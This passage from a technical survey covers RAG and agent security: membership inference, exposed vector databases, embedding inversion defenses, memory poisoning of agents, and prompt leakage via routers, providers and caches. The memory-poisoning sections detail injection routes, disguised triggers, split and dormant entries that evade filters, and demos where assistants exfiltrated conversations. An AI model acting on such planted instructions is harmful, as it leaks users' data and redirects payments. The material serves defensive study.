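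*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that the attack works because a system tends to answer questions about details found in only one document more accurately and consistently when it can retrieve that document. The attacker scores the answers and counts the document as present if the score passes a chosen threshold. The weakest attacker in *DCMI* can't see the model's internal probabilities and knows nothing else about the store. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) presents an attack that needs only five questions. Mistakes are likely when other documents contain the same facts, because the system can then answer correctly without retrieving the document being tested.

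A permission filter applied before Maya's search also helps here, because the text of a removed document can't affect her answer, which leaves her almost nothing to measure. A public chatbot that lets every visitor search the same store lacks this protection. The *Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also lists defenses that reduce the revealing differences between answers.

### Databases left open

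An attacker needs none of these techniques if the database accepts connections from anyone. The security company UpGuard surveyed 406 open instances of Chroma, a popular open-source vector database, and found that most were in rudimentary use. FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* cites a larger TrendAI Research count of 2,500 Chroma servers exposed to the internet between September and December 2025. The difference doesn't necessarily mean growth, because a server exposed to the internet may still require a password. Neither count measures how many of the databases held private data.

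LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) also covers vector databases, including Qdrant, Weaviate and Milvus. LeakIX puts much of the blame on software makers, arguing that shipping a product open to the internet by default is a design choice.

Turning on authentication does not help if the authentication is faulty. In November 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64513* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalog, described a flaw in Milvus that let an attacker bypass every login check and gain full administrative access. Three months later, OSV's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026) recorded another Milvus flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Milvus opened a management port by default, and part of it accepted a weak, predictable credential. Later versions of Milvus fix both flaws.

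ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (May 2026) reported that HiddenLayer researchers had found a flaw in Chroma that could let an attacker run code on an exposed server without logging in. Developers download the Chroma package nearly 14 million times a month.

A flaw in the surrounding application can have the same effect. AnythingLLM, a tool for building assistants, exposed the key to its Qdrant database through a setup page that required no login. According to PointGuard AI's *AnythingLLM Exposes Vector Database API Key to Unauthenticated Users*, the flaw affected versions before 1.10.0, with no confirmed reports of exploitation.

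An attacker who gets in this way bypasses any permission filter that runs in the assistant's software. Full administrative access also lets the attacker write to the database and so poison its contents.

### Noise, encryption, trusted hardware and deletion

A company can protect the embeddings themselves, but the search needs the same information that an attacker wants. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) calls adding random noise to each embedding a common defense against inversion, but noise can also change the search results. In the two-number example, Maya's query is (3, 4) and the contract passage is (4, 3), with a similarity of 0.96. Another passage, at (24, 7), scores 0.80. If the noise moves the contract by (1, −3), to (5, 0), its score falls to 0.60 and the wrong passage comes first. Less noise would preserve the order but make inversion easier. Elaasar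 and Lopes did not test noise, so their study does not show how much would stop the attack on current models.

Ordinary encryption protects the data on a stolen disk or backup and has little effect on searches. It doesn't protect a running database, because a standard similarity search needs the unencrypted vectors. Specialized cryptography can compare encrypted vectors, but it is much slower.

Some schemes transform the vectors in a way that still allows search. *Shadow Queries* describes one that multiplies all embeddings by a secret factor. If that factor is a single positive number, it offers little protection, because it doesn't change a vector's direction. For example, multiplying (3, 4) by 7 gives (21, 28), and an attacker who divides each vector by its length gets (0.6, 0.8) in both cases. Elaasar and Lopes's attack already includes this step.

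The *Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* mentions encryption that preserves the distances between vectors and is harder to undo. It keeps search results accurate, but it also preserves the pattern of which texts are close together, which vec2vec relies on. Jha and colleagues tested only ordinary embedding models, so it is not known whether vec2vec would work against such encryption. The survey concludes that privacy controls of this kind commonly reduce usefulness, speed or retrieval quality.

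Trusted hardware avoids the loss of quality. The database decrypts the vectors only inside a protected area of the processor that the hosting company's staff can't read, then runs a normal search. Searches are somewhat slower, the machines are more expensive, and the user has to trust the chip's maker. The hardware protects against a dishonest host, but not against a stolen password or an overly broad permission, because the database still answers queries made with either.

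Completely deleting embeddings that nobody needs removes the risk they pose. The DSK considers this an advantage of retrieval over training, because software can find and delete a single database entry, while removing a fact from a model's weights remains largely unsolved. To delete a document's data, the company needs a record of which passages and embeddings came from it. It also has to delete copies in backups and in old indexes built with a previous embedding model. Many vector databases at first only mark an entry as deleted and remove it later, because removing it from the index immediately can make searches slower or less accurate until the software rebuilds that part.

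Most companies will protect their data better by controlling access to the vectors than by altering them. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving embeddings the access controls and retention periods that suit the text they came from.

### Whether embeddings are personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to embeddings only if they count as personal data rather than anonymous data. The clearest guidance on this comes from the Bavarian data protection commissioner (BayLfD), who supervises the state's public bodies. *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell* says that vectors made from personal text are, as a rule, still personal data, because a similarity search on them allows conclusions about the underlying content. On this view, the vectors would count as personal data even if nobody could reconstruct a sentence from them.

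The DSK's guidance for Germany as a whole similarly requires a legal basis for running personal data through an embedding model and storing it in a vector database. People can also ask to access their data there or have it corrected or deleted.

The EDPB's draft guidelines, opened for public consultation in July 2026, set out a general test for the EU. Data is anonymous only if the likelihood of identifying someone is insignificant, given the means people are reasonably likely to use. Those means include hiring a specialist and, in some cases, unlawful access by criminals. Encryption alone does not make data anonymous, because it is meant to be reversible. The EDPB also advises reassessing whether data is still anonymous as techniques improve.

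Whether an embedding is personal data can depend on who holds it. Maya's company has the source documents, so for the company an embedding of a personnel file would be personal data. The same would be true for a hosting firm that stores the vectors on the company's behalf, because the draft applies the client's perspective to such a firm. An independent recipient with only the vectors has a better argument for anonymity, but inversion weakens it. The recipient would have to show that nobody could realistically identify anyone from the vectors, which is hard to claim for short texts embedded with a known commercial model.

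## Poisoning of persistent agent memory

A vector database mostly holds documents that someone chose to index, but an agent's memory also holds notes that the agent wrote itself, often just after reading text from a stranger. Suppose an attacker emails Maya in April, claiming that Harlow now receives contracts at a new address. Her assistant reads the email while summarizing her inbox and saves the address to its memory. Maya deletes the email, but the saved address remains. When she asks the assistant in June to send Harlow the renewed contract, it sends the contract to the attacker.

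Memory poisoning differs from the attacks described so far in its timing. The agent reads the planted text once, saves some version of it, and acts on that version in a later session, when the original has left the context window and may no longer exist. An ordinary prompt injection must be in the context window when the model acts on it. A poisoned document in a RAG store also lasts, but the attacker needs a way to get it indexed, whereas in memory poisoning the agent itself saves the text.

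### From the first reading to the later action

A planted text has to get through five stages before it does harm:

1. **Write.** The agent, or software around it, picks something from the session to save.
2. **Storage.** The memory system keeps it in some form, such as a full note or a short fact.
3. **Consolidation.** The system merges, rewrites, links or deletes entries as new ones arrive.
4. **Retrieval.** A later request brings the entry back into the context window.
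5. **Action.** The model does what the entry says, or relies on it.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle with two functions. Call the memory after session *t* Mₜ, the user's request xₜ, and the record of the session τₜ. Then

retrieved text for session t = R(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

R is the search, and U is everything the system does when it writes to memory, including consolidation. The record τₜ contains what the agent read and did. So if a poisoned note changes what the agent does in May, the record of May's session can produce a second poisoned note.

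*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways the write stage can start. The planted text may openly ask the agent to remember something. The developer's system prompt may tell the agent to save anything useful, so a false but relevant statement qualifies. The agent may summarize a long session when the context window fills up, and a claim that appears several times is likely to survive the summary. Finally, some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, including any step the attacker added.

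Memory designs differ most in what they store and what they retrieve. Mem0 has a language model extract short facts, which may drop the planted text. A-MEM saves each session as a note and links it to related notes, so much of the original wording stays. Graphiti also saves the session, but it builds a graph of entities and relations from it, and a search returns only relations. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the planted text word for word, but the search results omitted it. Letta has searchable archives and a small core memory that it loads into every session, whatever the user asks. Memora links extracted facts to the sessions they came from, so retrieving a harmless fact can also retrieve a poisoned session.

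### How attackers came to need less access

AgentPoison (2024), an early attack, optimized a trigger phrase that made an agent retrieve a malicious record, but it assumed that the attacker could write directly to the memory database. In MINJA (2025), the attacker needs no such access and only talks to the agent, leading it step by step into saving records with misleading reasoning. According to *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), MINJA needs a separate poisoned text for each question it targets, and it reaches other people only if they share a memory with the attacker or the attacker has got into their account.

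Zombie Agents (February 2026) moved the planted text to web pages that an agent finds while searching. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) object in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that this attack works only if the memory stores the same text hundreds of times, which a simple duplicate check would prevent. Trojan Hippo (May 2026) needs only one untrusted tool result. The planted text stays dormant until a later session, then makes the agent send out private data.

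GhostWriter, an attack developed by Torres and colleagues, requires only the victim's email address. They sent emails and calendar invitations to five memory systems running on four small or older models, then gave each agent an ordinary request. The agents stored about 98% of the planted texts and acted on about 60%. Many of the texts were polite false statements, such as a notice that a colleague's address had changed. A model they asked to look for prompt injections caught 85% of the texts written as commands but only 6% of the polite ones.

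### MemoryDojo

MemoryDojo compares memory designs under the same attack. It has 155 trajectories (sequences of sessions) built from the office, travel, banking and messaging tasks of AgentDojo, an existing benchmark. Of these, 93 stay within one kind of task, 31 mix all four, and 31 put a long history of harmless conversations before the mixed sequences. The attacker adds text to one tool result, normally in the first session, and does nothing more. The attacker's goals include sending an email to a set address, transferring $10 and recommending a particular hotel.

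Yang and colleagues first used ordinary planted texts, then optimized ones. The stronger model GPT-5.6-Sol optimized the texts using a description of the memory system, testing them on separate practice tasks and revising them based on where they failed. The table gives results for agents running on GPT-5.6-Luna in the 93 single-domain sequences. A run counts as affected if the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session. The last three columns are for optimized texts and count tasks instead of runs.

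| Memory system | Runs affected, ordinary text | Runs affected, optimized text | Later tasks that retrieved poison | Share of those acted on | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 45.7% | 71.0% | 93.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Memora (facts linked to sessions) | 38.7% | 66.7% | 92.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Graphiti (knowledge graph) | 24.7% | 30.1% | 30.6% | 30.4% | 9.3% |
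| Letta (core memory and archives) | 16.7% | 50.5% | 72.2% | 64.1% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 14.5% | 39.8% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 21.0% |

The last column is the product of the two before it:

share of later tasks affected = share that retrieve poison × share acted on when retrieved

For A-MEM, 0.934 × 0.471 = 0.440. The share of affected runs is higher, at 71.0%, because a run contains several tasks and counts as affected if any one of them fails.

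Graphiti did well mainly because its searches seldom returned the planted text. Letta and Mem0 retrieved it about equally often, but Letta's agents acted on it more than twice as often as Mem0's. Optimizing the text for A-MEM hardly changed the retrieval rate, which was already 89.8%, but doubled the share that agents acted on, which had been 23.4%.

A test that covers only the session in which the text arrives would miss most of the effect. With optimized texts, A-MEM agents followed the attacker immediately in 19.4% of runs and were affected later in 71.0%. For Graphiti agents, the figures were 4.3% and 30.1%.

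A long history of harmless conversations weakened the attack. In the 31 sequences with a history, the memory held about 48 conversations before the planted text arrived. Compared with the same tasks without a history, retrieval of the planted text fell by more than 30 percentage points for A-MEM and Memora, because it had more entries to compete with. The attack affected 4.7% of later tasks for A-MEM and 5.3% for Memora. It affected none for Letta, perhaps because the existing memories kept the planted text out of the core block.

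That is less reassuring than it sounds, because Memora's agents still carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 45.2% of runs. The optimizer had also tuned its attacks only on empty memories, and an attacker who tuned them on full ones might do better.

Results also varied by model. With GPT-5.4-mini, texts optimized for Luna affected 48.7% of later tasks on Memora but only 0.3% on Graphiti. A company can't estimate its own risk from this table unless it uses the same model and memory system.

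### Agents that save and load freely

Dash and colleagues compared two complete agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. Their June 2026 benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 attack cases. Hermes saved the attacker's content in 66.7% of cases on average, and OpenClaw in 34.3%. When the content was a false fact with no command in it, Hermes saved it in 64.5% of cases and OpenClaw in 8.3%.

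Hermes also acted more often on what it had saved. It copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw's model has to call a search tool to retrieve saved content. One type of attack tells the agent to save something when the user next gives a common reply, such as "yes". OpenClaw saved the content in 67.9% of these cases and later acted on 13.8% of what it saved, so about 9% of attempts succeeded. Hermes saved the content in 76.0% of cases and acted on 92.8% of what it saved, so about 71% succeeded.

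The features that made Hermes easier to poison also make an agent convenient, since users want it to remember things without being told to. The experiment was partly artificial, because in the email, web and Slack cases the agent received the planted text in a labeled block instead of fetching it. That was true for both agents, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between them.

### How planted text survives selective memory

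Memory systems that extract facts look safer, and older attacks work poorly against them. Wang and colleagues adapted AgentPoison to work through conversation and tested it on a personal assistant. It succeeded 72% of the time when the store kept text unchanged, but only 2% with Mem0, which extracts facts. They found three reasons for the difference. The extracting model sometimes dropped the trigger phrase as noise. Sometimes it saved the trigger and the malicious content as separate facts, so retrieving one didn't bring back the other. Sometimes it reworded the trigger, so it no longer matched the later query.

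Their attack, one of two from 2026 called MemPoison, addresses each of these problems. It puts the trigger and the content into one sentence in which neither makes sense alone, so the extractor tends to keep them together. It makes the trigger look like the name of a person, place or organization, since models usually copy names exactly. It also uses a trigger that moves any text containing it into one small region of the embedding space, away from ordinary memories, so that only queries with the trigger retrieve the poisoned entry.

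The attack succeeded 95% of the time on the Mem0 assistant with a single poisoned entry among 2,000 harmless ones. It never succeeded without the linking sentence. Retrieval stayed above 95% as the number of harmless entries grew to 7,000, so the dilution that weakened the MemoryDojo attack gives little protection here. Consolidation didn't remove the poison either, and the attack still worked 92% of the time after 40 rounds of harmless conversation with repeated summarizing.

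The attacker will struggle to get the trigger into the victim's query, because people don't normally type an invented name. The attacker has to hide the trigger in a document the victim will ask about, or share a workplace agent with the victim.

Wang and colleagues also tested Hermes with seven models, using an attack that stated a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference. The attack worked every time with three of the models, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6. But in a different setup, where separate software wrote the memory and Claude Opus 4.6 only answered from it, the model followed the poisoned memory 88% of the time. It was much better at refusing to save a bad entry than at disregarding one already in memory. This is a good reason to use a capable model to write memories, even though developers may be tempted to use a cheaper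 one.

### Notes that look harmless when saved

A filter at the write stage checks each entry before saving it. The other *MemPoison* paper (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the limits of this approach with 1,227 cases of three kinds. In the first, a single entry is openly harmful. In the second, the attacker splits the content among several entries. Maya's assistant might save that Harlow has two billing offices, that the second one handles large orders, and, a week later, the second one's bank details. None of these entries looks suspicious, but together they redirect a payment. In the third kind, a single entry has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as the month-end report.

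The table shows how often the poison changed the agent's answer, averaged over ten models.

| Defense | One harmful entry | Split entries | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Ranking trusted sources higher at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Consistency check before writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Several defenses combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The write check nearly eliminated the openly harmful entries but was much less effective against the other two kinds. Split entries work only if the search returns all of them at once. When it did, the agent went wrong in 83.6% of cases. Ranking by source made the search less likely to return a complete set, which probably explains why ranking helped against split entries and almost nowhere else.

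Gao and colleagues conclude that filters judging one entry at a time have a structural blind spot. That seems right for split entries, but the argument is weaker for dormant ones. Their example of a dormant entry is an instruction to blind-copy each monthly financial report to an outside address. A reviewer can spot the problem before any report is sent by checking whether the person who sent the text has any say over who receives financial reports. This check requires a record of the text's source, which a filter reading only the words lacks.

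### Memory attacks on real products

Researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning on several commercial products. In September 2024, Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made the ChatGPT app for Mac send the user's messages and its own replies to his server, even in new chats. OpenAI blocked the route used to send the data. In 2025, Rehberger planted a memory in Google's Gemini using a document that told Gemini to save it once the user typed an ordinary reply.

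In October 2025, Unit 42 poisoned the memory of an assistant built on Amazon's Bedrock service. Text on a web page got into the summary that the assistant wrote at the end of a session, and in a later session the assistant sent private conversation data to the researchers. Cisco's MemoryTrap attack on Claude Code, described earlier, began with a software dependency instead of a web page. Claude Code's notes are plain text files, so any program running under the developer's account can edit them, regardless of any rules about what the model may save.

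These were all demonstrations. The best evidence of attempts by outsiders comes from companies promoting themselves. Microsoft (2026) reported in February on websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. Along with a request for a summary, the prompt contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning and found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Companies can produce these prompts with freely available tools.

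Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* notes that a stored preference can affect later, unrelated conversations, including ones about health, finance and security. Counting prompts doesn't show how many assistants saved the preference or whether anyone bought something because of it. But the companies involved are ordinary businesses doing marketing, which gives them a motive to continue even if they steal nothing. A visitor whose assistant now favors one supplier would have little reason to suspect an attack.

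### Approval, source labels and expiry

The simplest defense is to ask the user before saving anything. This would probably stop many recommendation prompts, since few people would agree to treat a company they have just discovered as a permanent authority. The approval has to be separate from the conversation, because in the Gemini attack an ordinary "yes" triggered the write. The approval request should also show the exact text and its source. Even so, Maya might well approve a new address for Harlow, and she would have no reason to reject any of the three notes about billing offices.

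Provenance labels on memory entries let software treat Maya's own statements differently from a stranger's. Torres and colleagues' defense, AM-Sentry, uses this idea at three levels of strictness. Its middle level has a language model score each candidate from 0 to 1 and then applies fixed rules:

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The system saves an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1.0 and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction from such an email has a vulnerability of 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, and the system rejects it. But contact information has a type score of 0.1, so the false address for Harlow has a vulnerability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the model rates the address essential, its usefulness is at least 0.6 and the system saves it. This may partly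 explain why the middle level still let in at least 70% of GhostWriter's texts in most tests.

The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist and a second model that checks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. It reduced the share stored to 15% on average, except with the small Llama 3.1 8B, where it was 77%. Adding a check at retrieval brought successful attacks below 12%, or 20% with Llama, with little effect on the agent's ordinary work. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and did not test attackers who knew about the defense, so those figures are probably optimistic.

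Labels are more reliable when ordinary software sets them based on how the text arrived, because a model can be tricked into accepting that an email came from the finance department. The system also has to keep labels when it consolidates memories. If it merges a stranger's claim with one of Maya's preferences, it is safest to give the result the lower of the two trust levels. Separate stores for different trust levels make this easier. One could hold Maya's standing preferences and load every time, while the other holds outside claims that the agent may quote but not treat as rules. An outside claim can still be false, so a change of bank details needs a check with Harlow whatever its label.

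Expiry dates limit how long a poisoned entry can do harm. They work well for short-lived facts such as a delivery date but badly for lasting preferences, and they don't help if the attack succeeds before the entry expires. An entry derived from an older one should inherit its expiry date, because otherwise the poisoned content lasts longer each time the agent rewrites it.

A 2026 paper proposes shadow memory as a safeguard against threats that build up over many sessions. The term generally means a parallel record that the main system cannot alter. For an agent, it could store what each session read and saved, so that a monitor could examine the three billing notes together. But the monitor would then read the same untrusted text as the agent, and the company would have a second copy of its employees' private data to protect.

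### PerMIT and its proofs

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps untrusted memory away from the main model. A second model with no tools searches that memory, and the main model receives only a handle, which it can pass along without seeing the content. Before the content can reach the main model or a sensitive tool, a person or another model must approve it at a confirmation gate, which displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction.

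Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design, and the proof checker Lean has verified them for the single-user version. The first, called action integrity, concerns sensitive tools such as sending email. Every value that reaches one is either something the user typed exactly or something the user approved, character for character, for that tool. The second, reasoning integrity, compares two possible histories, A and B, with the same starting point and the same typed input but different untrusted memories. If DT is everything the gate displayed and decided, and Beh is everything the main model did, then

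DT(A) = DT(B) ⟹ Beh(A) = Beh(B)

Untrusted memory can influence the agent only through what the gate displays. In Maya's case, the assistant could not send the contract to the new address until someone had seen the address and its source, the April email, and accepted the address.

The theorems don't guarantee that the person decides correctly, so an approved value may still be false. Approval covers a value and a tool but not a purpose or a date, so if Maya accepts the address for a harmless question about delivery, the assistant may use it again to send the contract. The proofs also assume that the software labels and displays sources correctly.

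In tests on Trojan Hippo, no attack succeeded against PerMIT when a language model operated the gate. Without defenses, the success rate depended heavily on the model and the memory system, ranging from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in every configuration to 80% for Kimi K2.5 in two of them. When the gate accepted everything, attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time, so the separation seems to provide much of the protection even without careful review. The effect on usefulness depended on the reviewer. Kimi K2.5 scored 90 for usefulness with perfect gate decisions, 89 when it checked its own requests, and 50 when one small model operated the gate. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested attackers who search for wording that a particular reviewer will accept.

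PerMIT can also pool approvals, so that once enough users have accepted an entry for a tool, others may use it without asking. In the setting Jiang and colleagues analyze, the chance of promoting a poisoned entry to shared use is at most 0.9% per attempt, but that figure depends on assumed rates at which reviewers catch poisoned entries. The chance is higher if reviewers make the same mistakes, as copies of one model might.

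### Finding and removing a poisoned memory

When an agent does something strange, the first step is to stop it from writing or loading memories and to save a copy of the store as evidence. If the system logs what each session retrieved, an investigator can run the session again without one entry and see whether the behavior changes. Gao and colleagues extend this to pairs. If Δᵢ is how much the answer changes without entry *i*, and Δᵢⱼ how much it changes without both *i* and *j*, then

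interaction = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

Suppose a complete change counts as 1. If the harm needs both entries, removing either one stops it, and the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the two entries are copies, removing either one alone changes nothing, and the interaction is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Deleting the planted entries restored the correct answer in 95.7% of cases with one harmful entry, 88.9% of cases with split entries and 92.2% of cases with dormant entries. Gao and colleagues knew which entries to delete, but a real investigator would have to find them first.

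The next task is to find what the agent derived from them. In May, Maya's assistant might have used the false address to send Harlow an invoice, then saved a note that invoices go there. Deleting the April note leaves the May note in place. In MemoryDojo, with optimized texts on A-MEM, 62.8% of the sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one of these derived entries.

To trace the contaminated entries, a cautious investigator can first list every entry that the poisoned session created or changed. The investigator then adds every entry written in a session that retrieved anything on the list, and repeats this step until the list stops growing. The list will include some clean entries, since a session can retrieve a poisoned entry and ignore it. It might stay manageable with Graphiti, where about 31% of later tasks retrieved poisoned entries, but with A-MEM, where 93% did, it would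 cover nearly everything the agent had saved since the attack.

Rolling back is easier in that case. The company restores the memory as it stood before the poisoned session and, if it kept the later transcripts, rebuilds from the sessions that never retrieved poisoned content. To do this, it must take regular snapshots and keep them for longer than an attack is likely to stay dormant. Anything legitimate that Maya told the assistant in the discarded sessions is lost unless someone re-enters it.

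A rollback affects only the memory. The assistant may also have put the false address in Maya's contacts, a calendar entry or a saved procedure, where it could later read the address and save it to memory again. Someone should check those places, and the inbox if the original email is still there, before turning the agent's memory back on. Afterward, someone should test the tasks that would trigger a dormant entry, such as sending a contract or preparing the monthly report, with outgoing messages held back.

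## Who can read prompts and chat histories

Old transcripts help a company clean up a poisoned memory, but they also record whatever employees told the assistant. People paste contracts, medical notes and passwords into chatbots, so prompts and chat histories need the same protection as the material pasted into them.

Suppose Maya copies the Harlow pump contract into a chatbot that her company hasn't approved and asks for a summary. The chatbot's maker sends her request to a router, a service that passes it on to one of many inference providers, the companies that run models on their own servers. The table shows the contract's path, with typical times that may differ for a particular product.

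| Where the contract is | Who might read it | How long it may stay |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's browser | Extensions that can read the page, and any monitoring software her employer uses | Until she closes the page, though an extension can keep a copy indefinitely |
| The network | Nobody, but observers can see the size and timing of the encrypted data | As long as an observer keeps a recording |
| The router | The company that runs it, and any company it forwards the request to | From seconds to as long as its logs last |
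| The inference provider's servers | The provider, or an intruder | Seconds in use, and usually minutes or hours in a cache |
| The provider's logs | Authorized staff and contractors, and outsiders if a court orders disclosure | Often 30 days, sometimes years |
| Maya's chat history | Anyone who gets into her account or has a link she shared | Usually until she deletes it, plus some time for removal |

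### In the browser and on the network

A browser extension with permission to read web pages can copy a contract pasted into a chatbot before the browser encrypts it. In December 2025, the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy and related extensions, with about eight million users, were collecting conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. The chatbot's maker can do little about this, but an employer can allow only approved extensions on work computers.

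After the contract leaves the browser, encryption hides its text from Maya's internet provider or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi. It does not hide how much data passes or when. Chatbots usually send a reply a few words at a time, and encryption adds only a fixed amount to each piece:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + constant

If the constant is 20 bytes, a 26-byte piece contains 6 bytes of text. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the sequence of sizes and delays in a reply reveals the topic of the question. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers to recognize the money laundering questions from the encrypted traffic and tested them on versions not used in training.

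On the main measure, a perfect classifier scores 100% and guessing scores about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models, 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini models, and 71% to 78% for Amazon's Nova models.

The topic would be much rarer across a whole network than it was in the test, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated the results for one target conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could identify a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

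That projection depends on a small test set. When the observer tries to catch half of the target conversations, the share of alarms that are correct falls to 10.5% for several models. A single false alarm among about 2,340 ordinary questions would be enough to produce this figure, because it implies about 4.3 false alarms in every 10,000:

0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,340) ≈ 0.105

A test of this size can't show that the attack would stay accurate over millions of conversations, and McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting the results conservatively. But they also found that more training data made the attack stronger.

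OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding text of random length to each piece of a reply, as Cloudflare had done after an earlier attack. For one model hosted by Microsoft, this padding reduced the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or still think the padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques. In simulations, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most models. Fake packets also helped but doubled or tripled the traffic.

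The danger to Maya is limited. An observer who had trained a classifier to detect the topic might learn that she was asking about a supply contract, but would not see the contract's terms.

### Routers and inference providers

The router and the provider receive the full text. To find out who reads it there, the security company Dragos put bait in about two million prompts between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique web link and fake keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. If someone opened a link or tried a key, Dragos knew which prompt it had come from.

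Moore (2026) reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that attackers had broken into three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest breach, in which the thief took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Some of those requests had been rejected before a model ran, so the thief was probably copying traffic as it arrived. Someone was testing some of the keys within hours.

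Individuals on one marketplace collected customers' prompts without breaking in, by offering models at the lowest prices and turning on logging. A router had forwarded some of its traffic to that marketplace without disclosing it, so the router's customers could not have known that these sellers were involved.

Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab fetched links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It did so for about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", a setting under which the provider should not store prompts. Software can fetch links automatically, so an opened link does not prove that a person read the prompt. But 24 days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters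 of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy of the prompt.

This method cannot detect someone who reads a prompt without using the bait, such as a competitor interested only in Maya's contract. The providers tested may therefore have had more than three breaches.

In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (each a provider's connection for a particular model), some only as a precaution. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems, and it is adapting the bait method for regular checks.

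It can be hard for users to see which companies handle their chats. Fireworks, an inference company with more than 10,000 customers, was breached twice in October 2026, as Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The stolen data included credentials and datasets. According to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, the second breach also exposed some chats from Notion, a workplace app that used Fireworks. Many of the people in those chats had probably never heard of Fireworks.

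### Other users and the prompt cache

Another customer of the same provider may be able to learn something about Maya's prompt without breaking into anything. A model performs a long calculation on the prompt before it answers. To save computing power, providers often keep the intermediate results in a prompt cache and reuse them for later prompts with the same opening. OpenAI has discounted cached input by 90%.

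*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) showed that a shared cache can reveal prompts through timing. An attacker sends a guessed prompt and measures the delay before the first token of the reply. A short delay suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

Suppose a competitor knows the standard wording of the contract and wants its four-digit price. There are 10,000 possible prices, but if each digit is a separate token and the cache matches one token at a time, the competitor can find the digits in order with at most 40 guesses, ten for each digit. Many caches match only larger blocks of tokens, and the competitor may then have to guess all four digits at once. The competitor also has to reproduce everything before the price, including any question Maya typed above the contract. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that the size of the delay depends on the length of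 the shared text, the model, the hardware and how busy the system is.

Most providers now keep separate caches for separate accounts, but a router can undo this by sending everyone's requests through its own account. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 with prompts of 4,096 tokens. Separate accounts that connected directly showed no sign of sharing a cache. Through OpenRouter's account, all three providers showed some sharing:

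- Groq's responses stated how many tokens came from the cache, and every count reported showed that one user's prompt had matched another's.
- Fireworks returned the first token about 42 milliseconds sooner on average when the cache held a matching prompt.
- OpenAI reported a match in 4.8% of tests.

The sharing stopped when each user supplied their own provider account. Fahey used random letters and did not reconstruct anyone's real prompt, so the tests show that the leak existed but not how much an attacker could have read. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and may have changed its setup since.

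Fahey recommends that routers pass an identifier for each user so that providers can keep users' caches separate. *Mirage* (2026) points out that full separation also prevents harmless reuse, such as when thousands of requests begin with the same system prompt. A provider could reasonably share the cache for a public system prompt and keep everything after it separate for each user.

### Logs, staff and retention periods

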